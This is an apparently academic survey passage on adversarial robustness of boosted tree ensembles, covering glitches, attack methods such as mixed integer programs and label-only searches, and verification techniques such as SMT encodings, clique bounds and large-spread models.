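Every model that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and two almost identical inputs get different predictions if they fall on opposite sides of it. This is not a defect in itself, because when two nearby inputs truly belong to different classes, a model can classify both correctly only if its prediction changes between them. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) therefore does not count such a change as adversarial. Under the formal definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), an input the model already misclassifies counts as an error without any change.

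Local robustness ignores the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares definitions based on a changed prediction with definitions based on a wrong prediction. The two kinds of definition agree when the model is right about the original input and the allowed changes are too small to alter the true label. A budget of 3 is too small to alter the true label of a road sign.

For data in tables, whether a flipped prediction is an error depends on what the change represents. If someone tampers with a pump's temperature reading and this flips a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong. But if two pumps really run at 71.9 °C and 72.1 °C, one may be healthy and the other faulty, and a model that treats them differently may be right about both. Sometimes the rule a model is meant to learn has a sharp cut-off. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta et al.,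 2025) gives the example of a graduate school that admits only applicants above a certain grade. Two applicants with almost the same grade can then get different decisions, and a model that reproduces the rule has to flip at the cut-off.

Chandra and colleagues used nearby training data to separate expected flips from suspicious ones. They drew 2,200 random test points from ijcnn1, a public benchmark with 22 features, and used a verification tool to find points where changing each feature by up to 0.004 could flip the prediction. For features that run from 0 to 1, this is about one brightness level out of 256. The tool found 258 such violations of local robustness. The researchers called a violation anticipated if training examples within the same distance had different labels, unanticipated if those examples all had the same label, and inconclusive if there were too few to compare.

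The 258 violations belong to a robustly trained model. The study also reports results for an ordinary model of the same data.

| | Robustly trained model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | 35 | 133 |
| Unanticipated | 137 | 217 |
| Inconclusive | 86 | 46 |
| All violations | 258 | 396 |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that counting every violation as an anomaly would produce many false alarms. On this benchmark, though, 80% of the robustly trained model's violations and 62% of the ordinary model's were unanticipated, excluding cases with too little data to judge. These violations are suspicious because one of the two predictions disagrees with every training example in range. An anticipated violation may also be harmful. Mixed labels nearby show that a boundary has to pass through the area, but the model may have put it in the wrong place.

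### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues propose a narrower sign of trouble, called a glitch. A glitch occurs when one feature rises steadily within a small range, all the others stay fixed, and the prediction changes and then changes back. In their admissions example, the model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, which a single cut-off cannot explain.

Because trees split on thresholds, the score can easily jump and then reverse within a narrow range. Suppose the score at a grade of 8.6 is −0.2, which means rejection. One tree raises the score by 0.4 at a threshold of 8.62, and another lowers it by 0.4 at 8.68. The score is then +0.2 at 8.65 and −0.2 again at 8.7. Each split may be justified by a different group of applicants, but ordinary training doesn't check their combined effect within such a narrow range.

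Glitches are much rarer than violations of local robustness. Around the randomly drawn ijcnn1 test points, the researchers found 34 glitches in the robustly trained model and 31 in the ordinary one. Robust training reduced violations by about a third but did not reduce glitches. When the researchers searched the whole range of possible inputs instead of the neighbourhood of test points, they found glitches in almost every model they examined, though such a search can also find inputs that would never occur in practice.

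Their medical example shows why a glitch could matter and why this caveat is important. The team trained an XGBoost model to estimate whether a breast lump is malignant, using measurements of cells drawn from the lump with a fine needle. One measurement describes the concave parts of the cells' outlines, and higher values usually point towards cancer. The team found that, with the other features fixed at certain values, a slight rise in this measurement made the estimate fall sharply and then recover.

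| Mean concave points | Estimated probability of malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 80% |
| 0.0526 | 29% |
| 0.0539 | 71% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model would call the first and third cases malignant and the middle one benign. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was an anomaly. Their judgement is good evidence that the model's response makes no medical sense. But the case could not belong to a real patient, because one of the fixed values, the standard error of the cell radius, is −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative. The example therefore doesn't show that the model would misjudge a real patient's test results.

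An impossible patient also has no similar cases in the training data. Chandra and colleagues conjecture that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this. The conjecture fits Devos and colleagues' finding that adversarial inputs reach unusual combinations of leaves. If the conjecture is correct, more data from the sparse regions should remove many glitches, but it would not remove the flips that occur where examples of different classes lie close together.

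## How are such perturbations found?

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input moves the score fastest. This does not work on a boosted tree model because its score is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds. According to *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022), attackers without a gradient commonly estimate one from trial changes or search without one, for example with a genetic algorithm. An attacker who has the whole model can do better by working out which combination of leaves would flip the prediction.

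### The exact method

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs. If the solver runs to the end, its answer is the minimal adversarial perturbation.

Their worked example is a single tree with two features, here called x and y. The root tests whether x is below 2. If it is, the next node tests whether x is below 1; otherwise, the next node tests whether y is below 1. The original input has x = 0 and y = 3, so it reaches leaf 1 and its score is −2.

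| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Leaf value | Features to change | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x below 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x from 1 to just below 2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x at least 2, y below 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | x at least 2, y at least 1 | +2 | 1 | 4 |

The smallest change that flips the prediction is to raise x from 0 to 1. To let a solver find this change, the program describes the tree with two kinds of variable. Predicate variables record the answers to the comparisons: p₀ is 1 if x is below 2, p₁ is 1 if x is below 1, and p₂ is 1 if y is below 1. Each is 0 otherwise. Leaf variables, l₁ to l₄, record which leaf the input reaches. That leaf's variable is 1, and the other three are 0. Constraints then rule out impossible combinations.

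| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | A number below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | The root's answer decides between leaves 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | If the input is on the left, p₁ decides between leaves 1 and 2 |
| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | If the input is on the right, p₂ decides between leaves 3 and 4 |
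| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | The new score must not be negative (the mislabel constraint) |

The caption of the original drawing gives leaf 3 a value of +1, but the constraint uses −1. The answer is the same either way.

The objective is the size of the change, written in terms of the predicate variables. The number of changed features is 1 − p₁ + p₂, and the squared Euclidean distance is 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂. For leaf 2, where p₀ is 1 and p₁ and p₂ are 0, both formulas give 1. To minimise the largest change to any feature, the program needs one more variable, b, which must be at least as large as the change to x (2 − p₀ − p₁) and the change to y (2p₂). The solver then minimises b, and the minimum in this example is 1.

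A full model needs the same constraints for every tree, and the mislabel constraint adds up the leaf values across all trees. Nodes that make the same comparison share a predicate variable, so the solver cannot send x left in one tree and right in another. Users can also add their own constraints. For example, if a table stores a category as several yes-or-no columns, one extra equation ensures that exactly one column is "yes", so the altered row remains valid.

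The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but the time to solve it can grow much faster. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that finding a single altered input can take up to an hour, depending on the size of the model. For large models or large test sets, researchers therefore use faster searches that may miss the smallest change.

### Changing one feature at a time

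Kantchelian and colleagues' fast method aims to change as few features as possible. Each step tests every possible change to a single feature and keeps the one that moves the score furthest towards the other class. The method repeats this step until the prediction flips.

The imaginary three-pixel picture from the previous section, with pixel values of 101, 58 and 200 and a score of 1.3, shows the strength and limits of this method. The search starts by lowering the first pixel to 98, because this reduces the score by 1.2, to 0.1, which is more than any change to another pixel would. It then lowers the third pixel from 200 to 149, which reduces the score by 0.8 and flips the prediction. Two changed pixels is the minimum for this picture, but the third pixel moved by 51, and a different pair of changes flips the prediction without moving any pixel by more than 3. A search that minimises the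 number of changes can therefore be a poor test of robustness under a per-feature budget.

Recomputing the whole model for every candidate change would take too long with thousands of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues instead search each tree once, following every branch that the input could take if a single feature changed and dropping a branch as soon as reaching it would require a second change. Each leaf the search reaches gives a feature, a range of values for that feature and the resulting change in the tree's output. Adding up these output changes across the trees identifies the best single feature change. The search visits each node no more than once, so the work grows only slightly faster than the size of the model. The team used this method to create more than 11 million altered pictures for training.

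Perturbations are harder to find in deeper trees than in the three-pixel example because a leaf may be reachable only if two features change together, in which case neither change looks useful on its own.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

Zhang and colleagues search over combinations of leaves instead of feature values. In an earlier attack, described in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Papernot and colleagues looked for a nearby leaf with a different class. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to hundreds of trees. They start from an altered input that already flips the prediction and move it closer to the original input.

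The program lists the leaf that the altered input reaches in each tree. It then checks every list that differs from this one in a single tree and that some real input could produce. Among those that still flip the prediction, it moves to the one whose box is closest to the original input. It repeats this until no such move brings it closer to the original input.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the search starts from the picture 90, 70, 140, which fails all four tests and has a score of −1.3. The nearest picture to the original in the same box is 98, 61, 149, where the largest change is 51. Switching the leaf of the third tree lets the third pixel return to 200. The score is then −0.5, the prediction is still flipped, and the largest change is 3. One more switch moves the first pixel to 99, which shortens the Euclidean distance without reducing the largest change. The search then stops,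 having found a perturbation of the smallest possible size.

The search does worse when it starts from 90, 58, 140. Returning the third pixel to 200 would raise the score to +0.1 and undo the flip, unless the second pixel rose to 61 at the same time. Making both changes would switch two trees at once, so the search gets stuck at a largest change of 51. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by running the search from 20 random starting points and adding random changes when it stops. If several trees share a threshold, the program may switch all of them in one move.

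The search is fast because it can skip most trees. It can find a closer neighbour only through a tree whose threshold keeps the current box away from the original input. On a model for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the search examined about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

The team also tested a simpler version that moves past one threshold on one feature at a time. On the digits it was somewhat faster, but its perturbations averaged about twice the Euclidean length (0.229 against 0.108). Trying every leaf of every tree gave shorter perturbations (0.081) but took over 20 times as long as the leaf search.

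### Attacks that need only the label

An attacker who can see only the predicted class has even less information, because almost every small change leaves the label the same. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) therefore measure how far one has to move from the original input in a given direction θ before the label changes. They call this distance g(θ) and look for the direction that makes it smallest.

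The pump from the first section, at 73 °C and 4 mm/s, shows why this helps. Its model predicts "healthy" only when temperature is below 72 °C and vibration is below 5 mm/s. If temperature and vibration fall by equal amounts, the label changes after a distance of about 1.41. If temperature falls twice as fast as vibration, the distance is about 1.12, and if only temperature falls, it is 1. The score jumps at the threshold, but the distance shrinks gradually as the direction turns toward temperature alone, so an attacker can adjust the direction in small steps that each reduce the distance.

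To measure g, the method moves outwards in steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. Ten halvings narrow it about a thousandfold. To improve the direction θ, the method adds a random vector u, scaled by a small number β, and measures the distance again. The estimated slope is (g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β, multiplied by u. Cheng and colleagues average 20 such estimates before each step. Their proof that the search converges requires g to be smooth. For a boosted model it may not be, because the model's boxes have corners, so the evidence for trees is experimental.

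They attacked two LightGBM models, one trained on handwritten digits and one on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations.

| HIGGS: queries | HIGGS: length | Digits: queries | Digits: length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,229 | 0.346 | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| 11,139 | 0.218 | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| 29,598 | 0.170 | 32,230 | 0.551 |

On HIGGS, using seven times as many queries halved the length of the perturbation found, so an evaluator who stopped at 4,000 queries would have thought the model about twice as robust. On the digits, the extra queries shortened the perturbation only slightly, which could mean that the search was close to the true minimum or that it was stuck.

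Later work reduced the number of queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) needs only one query to tell whether a new direction is better. If the label has already changed at the current distance, the new direction reaches the change at a shorter distance. *BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) deals with searches that get stuck. It starts from many points, drops the unpromising ones early and uses the results so far to choose new ones. It needed about a tenth as many queries as repeated random starts.

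Zhang and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same ordinary XGBoost models. They tested two label-only attacks, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, as well as Cube, a random search by Andriushchenko and Hein that uses the model's score. Each size below is the largest change to any one feature, averaged across perturbations, with all features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Information used | Digits: size | Digits: time | HIGGS: size | HIGGS: time |
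|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | Whole model | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.004 | 52 min |
| Leaf search | Whole model | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.004 | 0.04 s |
| Cube | Score | 0.056 | 4.4 s | 0.005 | 0.86 s |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 0.117 | 28.7 s | 0.012 | 0.16 s |
| Sign-OPT | Label | 0.195 | 3.7 s | 0.009 | 0.47 s |

Times are per input. The exact program was slow, so its results come from 50 inputs, while most of the others come from 500. On HIGGS, the leaf search found perturbations as small as the exact ones, to three decimal places, about 87,000 times faster. On the digits, its perturbations were twice as large as necessary, at about 7 brightness levels out of 256 instead of 4. A test that used the leaf search with a budget of 5 levels could therefore pass many pictures whose classification a perturbation of 4 levels would change. Sign-OPT's perturbations were about 50 levels, so its results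 alone would make the digit model look roughly 14 times as robust as it is.

### Attacking the same model many times

Evaluators usually attack thousands of inputs to one model, and most attack programs start from scratch on each input. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) reports that successful perturbations of a given model tend to change the same few features. In sets of 10,000 perturbed digits and 10,000 perturbed spam web pages, more than 90% of the features each changed in at most 5% of cases.

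One method first attacks a few hundred inputs and identifies the features that change most often. For the remaining inputs, it keeps all other features fixed, which removes many branches from the trees and makes the search much smaller. On average it left about 19% of the features free. Any perturbation that flips the reduced model's prediction also flips the full model's, because the fixed features have the same values in both. If the search finds none, one may still exist that changes a fixed feature. This happened in 6.4% of cases on average and at most 11.8%. A mixed version therefore repeats each unsuccessful search on the full model.

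For XGBoost models, the mixed version made the exact program 1.6 to 5.5 times faster across ten datasets. Cascioli and colleagues also sped up Veritas, a heuristic search that looks for the most wrong score within a fixed budget instead of the smallest change. On two-class digit models, 10,000 full searches took about a minute with Veritas and 20 minutes with the exact program. The exact program thus took roughly 0.1 seconds per picture, compared with 375 seconds on Zhang and colleagues' ten-class model, so its practicality depends heavily on the model.

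### When a failed attack looks like robustness

The XGBoost model in the previous section seemed to resist an attack only because the attack estimated slopes of zero. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the source of that example, measured how large the resulting error can be. Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey trained XGBoost models on four security datasets and attacked each with three methods.

ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature slightly, measuring the change in the model's loss, and repeating this for every feature. Square Attack tries random changes within the perturbation budget and keeps those that increase the loss. HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted label. The researchers scaled every feature by its standard deviation and used ten budgets from 0 to 0.3. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over that range, so a model that no attack affects has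 an index equal to its ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

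Judged by ZOO alone, the phishing model would seem almost impossible to fool. Under Square Attack, its average accuracy was 36%.

The attacks made different numbers of queries, but the difference favoured ZOO. With 48 features, ZOO made 980 queries per input at each budget, while Square Attack made 150. Raising ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change its index on the phishing data. HopSkipJump had only eight rounds of 20 samples, and the researchers tested it on 120 inputs instead of 300. Its index on the encrypted traffic is probably high because the search was too short for 83 features.

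The figures in the table all come from single runs, but the researchers also repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack with five random seeds. On the phishing data, the average gap was 0.575 (standard deviation 0.029), compared with 0.618 in the table. The single run therefore slightly overstates the gap, but chance does not explain the gap itself. On the other three datasets, the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.55.

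A failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is robust, but some designers treat the missing gradient as protection. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of models partly because gradient-based attack directions are "largely uninformative" against trees. That is true of the trees' own gradient, but an attacker can find perturbations without it.

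Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small neural network to imitate an XGBoost model's probabilities, used the imitation's gradient to alter inputs, and then gave those inputs to the original model. They did the same to two tabular foundation models. In most settings across the three models and two network traffic datasets, the altered inputs flipped more predictions than random noise with the same size limit. The comparison with noise separates the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of the size of the change.

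Using several kinds of attack makes it less likely that all of them fail for the same reason. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) tested a defence against a label-only attack, an attack through a substitute model, and ZOO.

### Could the altered inputs occur?

A flip matters in practice only if someone could produce the altered input. Rajhans and Khawarey let every feature change independently and did not check whether the resulting input was valid. They describe the phishing features as having two or three possible values. If a yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, is "yes" for half the pages, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the largest change allowed is 0.15. Changing a 0 to 0.15 gives a value that no real page can have and that does not cross a threshold halfway between 0 and 1. The flips must therefore come from features with finer values or from thresholds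 very close to a recorded value, but Rajhans and Khawarey do not report which.

The network data raise a similar problem. The number of bytes in a connection depends on the number of packets, so changing one without the other can produce a record of traffic that no computer could send. The researchers also coded the names of protocols as numbers, and a value between two of those numbers doesn't correspond to any protocol. They acknowledge that some of their altered records may be impossible. Nassiri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own records too, and treat their result as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that an attacker could generate the traffic.

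Models can still be fooled when the search is restricted to values that can occur. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used a different phishing dataset, with 30 features that are each −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate). They allowed only increases in these values and gave each change an effort score. Making a surface feature of the page look fully legitimate scores 2, and doing the same for something that takes weeks to build up, such as a site's traffic history, scores 8. Their program tries combinations of changes in order of total score, lowest first, until the model accepts the page, so it always finds the lowest total score that works.

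The XGBoost model classified 96.5% of unaltered test pages correctly, but the median cost of getting a detected phishing page accepted was 2. As in Cascioli and colleagues' experiments, the changes were concentrated in a few features, with three accounting for 82% of them. The perturbations can be large by the standard of a per-feature budget, because a feature can move from one end of its range to the other. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and they edited rows of a table without building the altered pages. Some combinations of values in those rows might not occur on a real page, although each value could occur individually.

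## How can one prove that no such perturbation exists?

A proof of local robustness has to cover every input within the perturbation budget, including those that no attack has tried. For a boosted model this is possible in principle, because the score is constant inside each box and the number of boxes is finite. The most direct method lists every box within reach of the input and computes the score in each. The tool VoTE works this way, but Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that the number of boxes grows exponentially. VoTE therefore scales poorly to data with many features, such as images. Faster methods rule out many boxes at once.

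A model with one input pixel and two trees is enough to compare these methods. The pixel's value, x, is 101 and the perturbation budget is 3, so x can range from 98 to 104. The score is a constant 0.2 plus the outputs of the two trees. The first tree gives +0.4 if x is at least 99.5, the second gives +0.4 if x is below 102.5, and each gives −0.4 otherwise. The unaltered pixel meets both conditions, so its score is 1.0.

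### Writing the model as a formula

Einziger and colleagues translate the model and the robustness question into one logical formula and pass it to Z3, a "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", which may include linear equations and inequalities. They build the formula in stages, shown here for the two-tree model, where a and b are the trees' outputs and s is the score.

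| Stage | Formula |
|---|---|
| One leaf | x ≥ 99.5 and a = 0.4 |
| First tree | (x ≥ 99.5 and a = 0.4) or (x < 99.5 and a = −0.4) |
| Second tree | (x < 102.5 and b = 0.4) or (x ≥ 102.5 and b = −0.4) |
| Score | both tree formulas, and s = 0.2 + a + b |
| Opposite of robustness | 98 ≤ x ≤ 104 and s < 0 |

In a deeper tree, a leaf's formula contains every comparison on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf. Each input follows exactly one path, so it makes exactly one leaf formula per tree true.

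The last row describes a successful attack. If the solver finds a value of x that satisfies all the constraints, it has found a counter-example. If it proves that no such value exists, the model is locally robust at this input. In the example, s can be negative only if a and b are both −0.4, which would require x to be below 99.5 and at least 102.5 at the same time. No solution exists, so the model is locally robust at this input. With a constant of −0.1 instead of 0.2, x = 99 would give a score of −0.1, and the solver could return it as a counter-example.

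If the model has several classes, an extra formula selects the class with the largest sum. If it predicts a quantity, the last row instead requires the output to change by at least the permitted limit, δ.

Two shortcuts reduce the solver's work. The first, pruning, removes leaves that no input within the budget can reach. With a budget of 1, for example, x stays between 100 and 102, so each tree has only one reachable leaf and the score is fixed at 1.0. The program finds the unreachable leaves by comparing thresholds with the permitted range while it builds the formula, without calling the solver.

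The second shortcut splits the question by class. For a road sign with 43 possible labels, the program runs 42 separate searches, each checking whether one particular wrong class can overtake the original class. These can run in parallel. The program stops all the searches as soon as one finds a counter-example, and it proves robustness only if all 42 finish without finding one.

Einziger and colleagues tested the method on 200 house sales, allowing each of six floor-area and land-area features to change by up to 160 square feet and the predicted price by up to $100,000. The solver finished every case within its ten-minute limit for models with fewer than 500 trees, and 84% of cases for models with 500. Handwritten digits were harder to verify. With 100 trees and a budget of 1, the solver timed out on 0.5% of the images at a maximum depth of 3, 41.5% at depth 8 and 60% at depth 10.

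The 2019 paper describes itself as the first to verify the robustness of gradient boosted models, but in 2016 Kantchelian and colleagues had computed the minimal adversarial perturbation for two-class boosted models with their mixed integer program. If that perturbation is larger than the budget, the model is locally robust at the input, so their method also gives a proof. The 2019 paper added the logical encoding and covered multiclass and regression models.

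### Why verification can take so long

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that verification is hard in general. Deciding whether any input makes a sum of trees output a positive score is NP-complete, even with no limit on the size of the change. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

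The argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose which variables are true so that every clause is true. Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause into a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. The example clause is false only on the path where A is false, B is true and C is false. If the puzzle has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path has the value −13 and the tree's other leaves have the value +1.

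A choice that satisfies all 13 clauses gives a score of 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So a positive score is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could always decide quickly whether a sum of trees can be positive could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and trees trained on real data may be much easier to verify. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a more precise limit. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time for an exact answer grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 100 trees of 32 leaves, (2Kn)^d is about 41 million for two features but about 10^38 for ten. Exact verification is therefore manageable for large models with very few features, but the limit does not show that it is manageable for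 a picture with thousands of colour values.

### Adding up worst cases

A single tree is easy to verify. For each leaf that gives the wrong class, one computes how far each feature must move to enter the leaf's box. The largest of these distances is the size of the perturbation needed to reach that leaf, and the smallest such size over all wrong-class leaves is the size of the minimal perturbation that causes an error. Chen and colleagues show how to do this in one pass through the tree, so the time grows only linearly with the number of nodes.

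For a model with many trees, finding the worst reachable output of each tree separately and adding them up can give the wrong worst case, as the two-tree model shows.

| Pixel value | First tree | Second tree | Score with the constant 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 or 99 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 to 102 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 103 or 104 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum of separate worst cases | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

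The true minimum is 0.2. The trees' worst cases add up to −0.6, at which an attack could succeed, but they cannot occur together because the first tree's needs a dark pixel and the second tree's needs a bright one.

The true minimum cannot be lower than the sum of the worst cases. A positive sum therefore proves robustness, while a negative sum leaves the question open. In a model with hundreds of trees, many pairs of worst cases may require conflicting inputs, so the sum can be far below the true minimum.

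### Which leaves can occur together

Chen and colleagues reduce this pessimism by checking which leaves are compatible. They draw a graph with a point for every reachable leaf and a line between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. The cliques with one leaf from every tree are exactly the combinations of leaves that some input within the budget can reach.

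Checking the leaves in pairs is enough because, if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a common region. Circles do not have this property, since three circles can overlap in pairs and still leave a gap in the middle.

Listing every clique would take too long for a large model, so the method merges a few trees at a time. It lists the compatible leaf combinations within each small group and treats each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. It then adds up the worst cases of these larger trees. Merging the two trees in the example gives three compatible combinations, with totals of 0, 0.8 and 0. The lowest total plus the constant is 0.2, which is the exact worst case.

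In a larger model, each further round of merging tightens the bound but takes more time and memory. Stopping after any round still gives a valid bound. The program tries ten budgets, narrowing the range each time, to find the largest one for which it can prove that no adversarial perturbation exists.

For four ordinary models, the table compares this proved distance with the true minimum from the exact program. The features run from 0 to 1, and the distances and times are averaged over the inputs. The exact results for digits and HIGGS come from 50 inputs because the program was slow, and all other results come from 500.

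| Data | True minimum | Proved distance | Exact program | Clique method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Spam web pages | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

Across 18 models, half of them robustly trained, the proved distance was between 66% and 100% of the true minimum. The spam model had the loosest result. At a budget of 0.0006, the method would typically fail to prove that robust inputs are robust.

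Chen and colleagues also tried to speed up the exact program by letting its yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This gave much weaker proofs for little gain in speed. On HIGGS, the relaxed program took 50 minutes per input, and the lower bound it proved was only about an eighth of the true distance.

The clique method also works when features have different ranges. An evaluator can fix every feature except one, let that one take any value, and check whether the prediction can change. This would show, for instance, whether one broken or hijacked sensor could change the prediction for a given pump.

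### Following boxes and searching for the worst case

Abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, runs a program on a set of inputs at once. Einziger and colleagues describe its use on neural networks in the tool AI², which replaces the exact set of possible values with a larger, simpler one. A proof is still valid because the larger set includes every real case, but an apparent counterexample may be a false alarm.

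Decision trees suit this technique better, because a threshold cuts a box into two smaller boxes and no box has to be enlarged. In the two-tree model, the first threshold cuts the range 98–104 into 98–99 and 100–104, and the second cuts 100–104 into 100–102 and 103–104. The three resulting boxes have scores of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2. The tool Silva uses boxes this way for tree ensembles and gives exact answers for per-feature budgets. Its difficulty is that the number of boxes can multiply from tree to tree.

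Veritas, which the previous section described as an attack, can also produce proofs. It chooses a leaf from one tree at a time and keeps only combinations that some input can reach. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the worst compatible value from each remaining tree. It then extends the combination with the worst total.

Before Veritas chooses any leaf in the two-tree model, the lowest possible total is −0.6. If it chooses the first tree's −0.4 leaf, the second tree can only give +0.4. If it chooses the first tree's +0.4 leaf, the second tree can give −0.4. The lowest total is 0.2 in both cases, so after one step the search has proved that the score cannot fall below 0.2.

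If Veritas has to stop early, the worst remaining total is still an upper bound on how far the score can move. A variant of the search gives less weight to the trees it has not yet reached, so it completes some combinations sooner. Each completed combination corresponds to a real input, so it gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. The true worst case lies between the two bounds, which move closer together as the search continues.

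Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 searches for the smallest change that turns one chosen digit into another, each with ten budgets. Veritas proved a larger safe distance than the clique method in 15.5% of the searches and the same distance in the rest. In 99% of the searches, it found a counter-example at the next whole-number distance, which showed that its answer was exact. It usually reached the clique method's best bound much faster, and was more than 1,000 times faster in 59% of the calculations.

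Verification time also depends on the type of model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that boosted models were generally faster to verify than random forests, often by about a factor of ten. Among the boosted models, the robustly trained ones took the longest. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap in verification time comes from the training method.

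### Models built for fast proofs

Instead of improving the verifier, one can train a model that is easy to verify. Andriushchenko and Hein's one-split trees are an example, but a one-split tree cannot represent interactions between features. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) allows deeper trees and restricts their thresholds instead.

Adding up each tree's worst case may not give an exact result when those worst cases require incompatible changes to the same feature. Calzavara and colleagues prevent this with models they call "large-spread", in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the budget apart. Since a feature can move by at most the budget in either direction, it can cross thresholds in only one tree. The worst cases therefore don't conflict, so their sum is exact, and the time to compute it is proportional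 to the number of nodes.

The thresholds in the two-tree model are 3 apart, but a budget of 3 requires a gap of more than 6. If the second threshold were 108 instead of 102.5, the model would meet this condition. The pixel could then cross only the first threshold, and the sum of the worst cases would be 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.2, the true minimum.

The researchers modified LightGBM to train such models. Whenever a tree uses a threshold, the program bars later trees from using thresholds too close to it. This restriction can be severe. For a budget of 3 on a 256-value scale, at most 37 trees can use any one pixel. A yes-or-no feature has only one useful threshold, so only one tree can use it. Training may have to stop early because too few thresholds are left.

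The restriction had little effect on accuracy in the researchers' tests, which used three two-class tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses, the digit 2 from 6, and spam web pages from others. With per-feature budgets, the large-spread models were as accurate as ordinary ones to the nearest percentage point. However, all three tasks are easy, with accuracies of at least 97%, so accuracy might drop more on harder tasks. An earlier version for trees that vote, described in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), lost some accuracy.

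The next table gives the total time to verify 500 inputs. Silva verified ordinary models, and the researchers' own tool verified large-spread models of the same size.

| Task | Budget | Silva, ordinary model | New tool, large-spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.03 | 3 s | 3 s |
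| Spam web pages | 0.0004 | 216 s | 5 s |
| Spam web pages | 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |

Silva was at least as fast as the new tool on the digits, and the researchers could not explain why. On the other tasks, Silva's running time rose steeply with the budget. The new tool took between 2 and 26 milliseconds per input throughout, which is fast enough for many systems to attempt a proof with every prediction and send unproved cases to a person.

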